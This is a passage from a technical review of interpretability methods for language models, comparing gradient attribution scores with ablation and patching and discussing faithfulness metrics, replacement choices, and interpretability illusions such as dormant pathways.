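With five steps, the correction reduced errors by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would take an estimated 25 GPU-days or so per task in models of that size. But as defined, the correction needs a separate curvature term for each component, and each term takes at least one more backward pass. Patching the component directly takes one forward pass, which is usually less compute than a backward pass, and has no approximation error. Computing the warning sign also requires the extra backward passes, because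 it includes the curvature term. Unless the terms can be computed in bulk, the method seems more useful for understanding why scores fail than for replacing direct patching.

### Integrated gradients in reasoning models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) compared integrated gradients with ablation in two models that reason at length before answering, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly. Some prompts included the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong.

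Im and colleagues trained a small network to add a vector, called an edit, to the residual stream at each token. The edits had to make the model's predictions on a prompt without the opinion resemble its predictions on the same prompt with it, or the reverse. They scored each edit with integrated gradients, using 16 steps. For each response, they then removed the five edits with the largest scores and five others chosen at random, one at a time, and measured how much the resemblance weakened.

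| Score | Gemma, median rank correlation with ablation | DeepSeek, median rank correlation with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

RelP is a gradient method that changes the rules for the backward pass, for instance by replacing the slope of an activation function f with f(x)/x. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes it as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients, but here it was a much worse predictor of the effects than the size of the edit.

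The correlations for integrated gradients are fairly high, but the choice of edits inflates them. If a score always ranked the five selected edits above the five random ones, in agreement with their effects, but ordered the edits within each group at random, its rank correlation would average 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore don't show that the order of the top five is meaningful. The correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every token for ten responses. They suspect this is because most tokens have small scores, so noise affects their order more.

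The high-scoring positions did matter in the original model. They were concentrated in the question and in filler tokens such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. When Im and colleagues patched the original activations at these positions, without the trained edits, they recovered 16.2% of the difference between the two conditions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, several times as much as when they patched the same number of random tokens. Most of the opinion's influence lay elsewhere or didn't transfer through the patch.

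Gradient scores and patching agreed more closely in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, where both identified the same attention layer and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35. The two analyses used different sets of prompts, so their agreement is less likely to come from a peculiarity of the wording.

### Scoring whole sets of components

The comparisons so far concern single components or edits. A ranking can also serve to select a circuit, a set of components that is supposed to carry out a task together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for this purpose. It keeps the top-ranked part of a model, replaces everything else with its values on another prompt, and computes

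faithfulness = (circuit − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

from the logit differences. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards components that help the model give the right answer. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, so a method does well on it only by also including components that work against the answer.

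Attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits on tasks including the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Methods that learn which components to mask also did well. This is good evidence that gradient rankings can select useful sets of components, but it doesn't show that each component in a set is important by itself, or that components outside it are unimportant. In the network where either of two components is enough, a circuit needs only one of them, and removing that one from the full model changes nothing.

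In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution, a method that learns the ranking, took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It mixes each component's ordinary value with its value on another prompt using these weights, measures how well the model still does the task, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because k varies, the same scores have to work for circuits of every size.

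Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first adjustment is equivalent to a gradient score, up to a constant shift, and that the expected scores after one step are equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training then accounts for the effects of changing many components together. They argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, since only the order of the learned scores matters and the scores needn't sum to a particular value. Bilodeau and colleagues had also recommended methods that optimise directly for the user's task.

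Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These figures are areas under the faithfulness curve, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The winning circuits must therefore exaggerate the behaviour, probably because they leave out components such as GPT-2 small's head 10.7 that push against the right answer. Such a ranking is good at finding what promotes an answer, but may poorly describe how the full model arrives at it.

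Arora and colleagues identify this flaw and another. The area under the curve depends mostly on large circuits, and half of its width covers circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half alone, because the full model always scores 1. They therefore add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the circuit still prefers the right answer.

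### From attribution to ablation in parameter decomposition

Research on parameter decomposition first used gradient attribution as its test of importance, then abandoned it. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, such that only a few parts are needed for any one input. Training such a decomposition requires a way to decide which parts an input needs.

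In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a version that used gradient attributions to select a fixed number of parts for each input. This method often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution, even in small artificial networks. The paper suggests that the attributions may be part of the problem, because they only approximate the effects of ablation and become unreliable when a saturated softmax makes the gradients very small. This is the same error as with the sigmoid, but the consequences are worse because the decomposition learns from the faulty scores.

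*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) followed in June with a method that needs neither attributions nor a number of parts fixed in advance. It defines a part's importance by how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the output. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part, and the method multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays intact, and a lower g lets the part shrink more, down to nothing at g = 0. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g, so a part keeps a high g only if ablating it changes the output.

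However, random ablations can overlook redundancy. Suppose that any one of ten parts is enough to produce an output of 1, so that the output is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a₁₀), where each a is the fraction of a part that remains. If all ten have g = 0, random ablation leaves an average output of 0.999, so the parts look unnecessary, even though removing all ten reduces the output to 0.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the most damaging combination of permitted ablations and train the decomposition to withstand it. They want the important parts to reproduce the model's output however the other parts are ablated. Nobody had checked whether the stochastic method met this standard on a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far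 smaller than the models in which researchers routinely rank components by gradients. They still use gradient attributions to trace how the parts influence one another, after ablation has determined which parts matter.

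## Testing the top-ranked components by intervention

A high attribution score amounts to a prediction that altering the component will change the output. An analyst can test this by altering the component, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. The result depends on several decisions the analyst makes beforehand.

### State the claim and what would refute it

The claim "These heads are important for the indirect-object task" is consistent with almost any result, because a drop of 5% and a drop of 95% would both support it. A testable claim specifies the components, the alteration, the output measure, the inputs and the smallest effect that would count. For example, one could claim that replacing the outputs of GPT-2 small's three Name Mover Heads with their averages over three-name sentences at least halves the mean logit difference. The measured drop was 5%,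 so this claim is false.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured its preference between the answers "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct, but the preference shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They looked for a set of up to 12 heads that explained this shift. A set passed if ablating it removed at least 85% of the shift, and if copying in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs reproduced the shift to within 30%. When all the Bs came first, a single head passed, and ablating it removed 91% of the shift. When all the Cs came first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66%, so the set failed.

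But the first shift was only 0.24 logits, while the second was 1.97. The 12 heads that failed therefore removed about six times as many logits as the head that passed. Researchers should state whether a claim is about the share of an effect or its size.

### Choose the replacement

Each common replacement removes something different:

| Replacement | What it removes | In its favour | Against it |
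|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including what is the same on all inputs | Needs no other data | The component may never output zero in normal use |
| Mean over a set of inputs | Whatever varies within the set | Usually closer to normal values | Keeps whatever the whole set has in common |
| Value on a random input | Whatever varies within the set | A value the component really produces | Brings in information from the other input |
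| Value on a matched prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Isolates one property | Somebody has to construct the pairs |
| Optimal constant | All information about the particular input | Disrupts later layers least | Needs an optimisation for every component or group |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, while spoofing gives them false information. For example, a replacement head output taken from a sentence about Anna may push the model towards "Anna". The model then favours the right name less, partly because of the information the replacement added.

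Their optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant, chosen by gradient descent to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so this deletes all the information the component's output carried about it. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage such a replacement does must come from spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. By this reasoning, about nine tenths of the effect measured by zero ablation for a typical component comes from spoofing.

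The choice of replacement value also changes the ranking. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking they got by replacing a component's output with its value on the same sentence with unrelated names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation therefore suits claims about how well the model could do without a component. To test whether a score predicts what it is supposed to, an analyst should use the replacement whose effect the score estimates. This is usually zero for direct logit attribution, and the component's value on the other prompt for attribution patching. Repeating the test with a different replacement then shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

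In May 2026, an independent researcher reported a case where it did. They had trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and chosen the latent whose activation rose most on sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. To find the head that drives this latent, they ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time:

| Head | Change in the latent's activation, zero ablation | Change, mean ablation |
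|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 is the latent's source. But none of these heads lowers the activation when mean-ablated, and head 2 changes it the most. The researcher had already written half of an explanation naming head 3 as the source before trying mean ablation.

They put more trust in mean ablation, because a head's output is never exactly zero in training. However, they averaged over the same kind of sequence, which always contains a repetition. The average may therefore still carry the information that a token has repeated to later layers, in which case the latent would stay active even if head 3 were its source. Averaging over sequences without repetition would be a better test. A safer finding is that ablating head 6 reduced a different latent's activation by about 30% under both methods.

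### Remove, restore or steer

An analyst can damage a working run or repair a broken one, and can do either to the chosen components or to everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations:

| Starting point | Alteration | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Working run | Ablate the chosen components | The behaviour disappears |
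| Broken run | Restore the chosen components | The behaviour returns |
| Working run | Ablate everything else | The behaviour remains |
| Broken run | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Ablating the chosen components tests whether they are necessary, and restoring them tests whether they are sufficient. Neither test can replace the other. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one to a broken run recovers the whole output. If both are needed, restoring only one does nothing. Removal can also lower performance by disrupting the model in an unrelated way, so Li and colleagues required both removal and recovery.

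Barez and colleagues turn necessity and sufficiency into scores:

necessity = 1 − (mean output with the set ablated) / (mean output of the full model)

sufficiency = (mean output with everything else ablated) / (mean output of the full model)

The three Name Mover Heads have a necessity of 0.05 on the logit difference, while the 26-head circuit for the same task has a sufficiency of 0.87. Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a set has negative necessity if ablating it improves the output.

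Steering is a good way to test a claim that raising a component's activity produces a behaviour. It can reveal an effect on prompts where the component is normally inactive and ablating it would change nothing, as when OpenAI's researchers steered a well-behaved model towards misalignment. It doesn't show that the model uses the component when it produces the behaviour without steering. An analyst should try several steering strengths, including some that keep the component's activity within its normal range.

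### Match the positions and the output measure

Direct logit attribution scores what a component writes at the last token, so a test of the score should alter the component only at that token, as Li and colleagues did. A test that alters the component at every token also measures the effects of its output at earlier tokens, which the score does not include.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave 17 language models sequences of words that follow patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next word should be B. They scored heads by attribution patching at the last token, then set the highest-scoring heads to zero at every token. They point out that the score and the ablation test different interventions, and they rely on the ablation to draw conclusions about performance. The ablation shows how removing those heads affects the model, but it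 checks the scores less directly, because a head that mainly works at earlier tokens could have a low score and a large effect.

The test should also use the same output measure as the attribution score. Accuracy is easy to understand but insensitive when a model is nearly always right, as in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, where GPT-2 small scores 99.5% on a copying task. Logit differences can show smaller changes, but not those that raise or lower both answers' logits equally.

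Recording more than one measure is often useful. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads, out of 5,120, with the highest attribution patching scores, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to zero. The prompts offered four options, so a model that had only lost track of the pattern and guessed among them would have scored about 25%. The removal probably damaged something more general, such as the model's ability to answer with one of the options. Computing accuracy among the four options alone would help separate the two kinds of damage.

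### How much the details matter

Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two used the same method. They then repeated the test in which Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit had retained 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, changing one detail at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Rises, with a median well over 100% |
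| Replace outputs with values from single sentences instead of means | Falls |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Falls |
| Compute the means over more sentences | Rises |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

The last change involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. The averages are 2.75 and 2.5, so the circuit retains 91%. But the percentages for the two prompts are 80% and 200%, which average 140%. When the full model hardly prefers either name, the percentage for a prompt can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. They found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

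Some of these choices have a right answer, because the circuit being tested determines what to ablate. The indirect-object circuit specifies connections between heads at particular tokens, so a test of it should ablate connections at those tokens. That version of the test is also one of those that gave a score above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does.

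The choice of replacement value has no single right answer, because it partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Both results are correct, but when the value is set to zero, working out the position becomes part of the circuit's task.

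### Test single components, then groups

Analysts first ablate components one at a time to find which ones the model can't do without when the rest of it is free to respond. Self-repair can hide a component's contribution in this test, so they ablate groups next. Adding up the single effects isn't a reliable way to estimate a group's effect, because in a network where either of two components is enough, both single effects are zero even though ablating the pair has an effect.

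Nobody can test every possible group, so Li and colleagues narrowed the search in stages:

1. They ranked all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution changed with the number of Bs, and kept the top 192.
2. They altered each of these separately and kept 48.
3. They built up a set one head at a time, each time adding the head that most improved the combined removal and recovery score of the whole set.

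The last stage takes at most 510 tests of sets, and it can reveal that a head matters only in combination with others. But a backup head that is inactive in normal runs may be excluded before this stage, because its direct contribution and its effect when altered alone can both be zero. To look for backups, an analyst can ablate the main components first, then measure the others again.

Researchers should also test a group of components on inputs they did not use to select it. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbolic yes/no prompts, then ablated them on a task where the model judges which of two statements is supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

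It is better to test several group sizes than to settle on one. The researcher with the Gemma autoencoder ablated growing numbers of the latents that responded most strongly to repetition:

| Latents ablated | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10.1 |

Intervening on fifty random latents lowered the score by less than one point, so the list contains latents that matter. Intervening on the top five caused only about a quarter of the drop caused by the top fifty, and the model started at about 58%, so most of its ability survived. The curve would not support a claim that a handful of latents is responsible. The drop for the top fifty also varied between 10.1 and 18.8 points when the researcher retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points.

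*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers a rule for choosing a group's size, which is to take the heads with the largest single effects until they account for half of the sum over all heads. It also measures how widely the effects are spread:

effective number of heads = (sum of effects)² / (sum of squared effects)

Ten heads with equal effects give 10. One head with an effect of 4 and four heads with effects of 1 give 64/20, or 3.2. Both calculations work best when the effects have the same sign, because the effects of a head that supports the answer and one that opposes it equally sum to zero, although both heads matter.

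### Test components from the rest of the ranking

Testing only the top of a ranking can't reveal important components that scored too low.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports the effect of ablating each of a model's 1,024 heads separately on nine tasks, in two versions of the model. A score based on how heads route information had selected ten heads for each task. Only 31 of these 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest effects on their task in one version, and 46 in the other. Random selection would have produced about nine, so the score was informative. But even if all ten heads selected for a task had been among the 100 with the largest effects, finding the other 90 would still have required the full set of ablations.

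When testing every component is impractical, an analyst can test a random sample of the lower-ranked ones to estimate how many important components the ranking missed. Suppose that an analyst has tested the top 50 of 1,000 components and draws 100 of the other 950. If none of the 100 has a large effect, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than 26 of the 950 do, though there may still be some. An analyst who knows which components a score tends to underrate should test more of them, such as those in early layers when the score is direct logit attribution.

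The analyst also needs a random sample to measure fairly how well scores agree with effects. The comparison of five top-scoring edits with five random ones showed that mixing the two in equal numbers inflates the correlation. The analyst should either compute the correlation on a random sample of the whole ranking or weight each component by how many others it represents.

### Divide a fixed budget of runs

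For a model as small as GPT-2 small, the best plan may be to test every head. Testing 1,000 components on 100 prompts would take 100,000 runs, and an analyst who can afford only 30,000 might divide them like this (leaving out the few undisturbed runs needed for comparison):

| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| The 50 highest-scoring components separately, on 100 prompts | 5,000 |
| 100 random components from the other 950, on the same prompts | 10,000 |
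| The top 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 together, each with ten random groups of the same size | 5,500 |
| 50 random subsets, each containing 5% of all components | 5,000 |
| 45 components or groups again, on 100 new prompts | 4,500 |

The random components get more runs than the top 50 because they represent 950 others. If one has a large effect, its neighbours in the same layer are good candidates for some of the remaining runs. The final row is for the largest and most surprising effects, since luck may have contributed to both.

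An analyst can check whether 100 prompts are too many by running a pilot that measures the same components on two separate sets of prompts and compares the rankings. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports a rank correlation of 0.974 between two such sets for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. When the rankings agree that closely, extra runs are better used to test more components than to add more prompts.

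### Compare predicted with measured effects

The simplest summary is the **rank correlation** between the components' scores and their measured effects. It ignores the scale of the scores, so it works even if the scores and effects are in different units. It also gives every component equal weight, which can mislead when most of them hardly matter, because noise then determines much of the order. Im and colleagues suspected this when their correlations fell after they included every token.

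Pinier and colleagues compared attribution patching scores with measured patching effects across the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The rank correlation was only 0.60, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which depends mostly on the few large effects, was 0.983. The two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, and the top-150 lists by 91%. The scores therefore identified the most influential heads very well but were much worse at ordering the rest, so reporting only one of these numbers would have been misleading. If scores and effects share a unit, the average absolute difference between them is worth reporting too, because scores that are all ten times too large still correlate perfectly with the effects.

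A second measure is the **top-k drop**, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use for scores of input tokens. For components it becomes

top-k drop = output of the full model − output with the k highest-scoring components ablated

Intervening on the top-ranked components tests the list that the analyst wants to report. The test needs a comparison with random components, because removing enough of any model will damage it. Pinier and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their attention followed the odd word out in each pattern. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%, so the first drop is not evidence that the ranked heads matter more than others. Removing heads ranked highly by attribution patching lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage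 points more than removing random heads, averaged over the 17 models.

The top-k drop doesn't show how much each of the k components contributes to the effect, and one of them may be responsible for all of it. It also doesn't account for any score outside the top k.

The third measure, the **linear datamodeling score**, uses all the scores. The analyst ablates many random subsets and predicts each subset's effect by adding up its members' scores:

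linear datamodeling score = rank correlation, over random subsets, of (sum of the subset's scores) with (measured drop in output)

A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order. With the 50 subsets budgeted above, an analyst could distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from 0.8, but not reliably from 0.5.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ran a similar test with ordinary correlations on ResNet-50, treating its 22,720 convolutional filters as components. Their table of average correlations, abridged, compares three ways of scoring the filters:

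| Source of the scores | 5% of filters ablated | 10% of filters ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate of each filter's effect | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Measured effect of ablating each filter alone | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Regression on 100,000 random group ablations | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The measurements in the second row are exact, but their sums poorly predict the effects of removing large groups of filters. A linear datamodeling score can therefore be low even when the individual scores are correct, because the components may interact. The regression does better because it estimates each filter's average effect when many others are also missing. This makes it better for predicting the effect of removing hundreds of filters at once, but not necessarily the effect of removing one filter from an otherwise intact network.

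## Checking whether the intervention itself misleads

Ablating or patching a component shows how the output responds to that particular change, but analysts usually want to know what the component does in the unaltered network. The intervention may mislead them about this because it can produce activations that never normally occur, and later layers can react to those activations in ways they otherwise never do.

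### Activations the model never produces

Combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose two neurons' values on some class of inputs always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Given enough pairs of inputs, patching single neurons will eventually produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

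Grant and colleagues also found such departures with three methods in common use: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. They don't conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, because a departure matters only for some claims. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

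W(h + v) = Wh

and adding v changes nothing downstream. A claim about the layer's output survives this, but a claim about one weight inside the multiplication may not, since the individual products change even though their sum doesn't.

A small network from the same paper shows a harmful case. It has three hidden units and adds up their values, and a positive total means class A:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

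u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

To turn class B into class A, the analyst adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
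| B, first input, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention flips the output to A for both B inputs. The first flip happens through u₃, which is inactive on all four ordinary inputs. The second happens through u₁, which also responds to an ordinary A input. An analyst who looked only at the output would count both flips as successes, although the first gives no information about how the network normally recognises A.

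One safeguard is to record which units become active in the altered run and check whether they are ever active in ordinary runs. That would expose u₃. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural A activations and checking whether the flip still occurs. That check is too strict in this example. Both altered activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0, so the flips through u₁ and u₃ both disappear. The new point lies midway between the two A inputs, and the network never produces that activation either.

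An alteration can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the network classifies the altered first input as C when the context value is above 0.75, but classifies any unaltered input as C only when it is above 1.25. Tests with low context values would miss this difference, so interventions are worth repeating on varied prompts.

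The paper's proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which subspace to patch. During learning, it penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the properties that the patch is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic network, the penalty cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% both with and without it. Subspaces with smaller departures also tended to work better on classes left out of training.

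Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. The penalty also doesn't help when ablating a whole head, because there is no subspace to learn.

Comparisons between directions also need a check on the size of the edits. In *What Would Falsify It?*, one result passed its control, but the edits along the tested direction and the control direction turned out to differ in size. Scaling both directions to length 1 doesn't prevent this, because the size of an edit also depends on how far the activations extend along each direction.

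### Training the model on the alterations

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a much stricter standard. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included the altered states that those interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

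Guide Labs built its language model, Steerling-8B, around this idea. During training, the model reconstructs text in which a mask token replaces some of the words, so masking a word to measure its influence puts the model in a familiar situation. Edits to the concepts that the model represents internally are valid only if they stay within the range of values seen in practice.

Knocking out heads in GPT-2 small would fail the validity condition, since the model wasn't trained with whole heads replaced. Nearly every other ablation of an ordinary language model would fail it too. The condition seems too strict as a rule for what counts as evidence. If several different replacements all produce the same large drop, a peculiar reaction to one of them is unlikely to be the cause, even though the model never encountered any of them in training.

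The two conditions may also be too weak, because training a model on altered inputs gives the developer control over how it responds to them. Hsia and colleagues exploited a similar freedom in text classifiers, whose explanations often consist of a few marked words. Two standard scores test such an explanation by deleting words:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the marked words)

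sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted. If the marked words were responsible for the prediction, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero.

Hsia and colleagues greatly improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because whole texts, marked words alone and leftover text look different, so a model can treat each differently. For example, if a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, the review without its marked words 0.7, and the marked words alone 0.6, then comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If a modified classifier gives the leftover text 0 and the marked words alone 0.9, comprehensiveness rises to 0.9 and sufficiency falls to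 0, while the predictions and explanations for whole reviews stay the same.

A classifier trained to respond like this could meet both of Madsen and colleagues' conditions. High scores for the marked words would correctly predict the effect of deleting them, and training would have covered the deletions. The same method should also work on components. If a developer trained a model to fail whenever certain heads were missing, ablation would make those heads look essential even if the intact model hardly used them. Anyone judging such a result should find out whether the developer trained the model on the test, and repeat the test with a replacement that the training didn't include.

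### Patching a dormant pathway

Researchers often suspect that a behaviour depends on one direction within a component rather than on the whole component. To patch a direction v of length 1 from an activation h′ into an activation h, they compute

patched h = h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output exactly as intended by activating a pathway that is idle in ordinary runs. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes

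y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but it is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is connected but dormant, since it is always 0. Here is what happens when an analyst patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What the analyst patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
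| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the patched direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads that difference evenly over h₁ and h₂. This raises h₂ to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₁ alone, h₂ alone, or both in full has no effect.

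Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Four heads steer the Name Mover Heads, mainly through a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction where patching makes the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They ran DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and on the residual stream after layer 8.

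| Patched from a prompt with the names in the other order | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

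(Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that the Name Mover Heads ignore when choosing where to attend.)

The direction in the MLP has a much larger effect than the whole MLP. It loses most of that effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also searched an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so this is good evidence that such a search can find an effective direction in a place that plays no part in the task. They expect the same to happen in most MLPs that lie between two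 components communicating through the residual stream.

Another possible reading is that the MLP might contain two real signals about name order that cancel each other. Patching the whole MLP would then have no effect, while patching one direction would separate the signals. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, partly because nearly perfect cancellation would have to be common.

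### The reply, and what remained in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part of a genuine direction can make it look illusory. In the copying network, the direction h₃ carries the signal. Removing the part of h₃ that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

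However, that figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling this vector to that length returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues, who note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it eliminates the loss.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test here, because the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ now passes too. The network has a single output, so removing everything that doesn't affect the output can leave only one direction, whichever one the analyst started with. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions remain, so the test can at least give different results for different directions.

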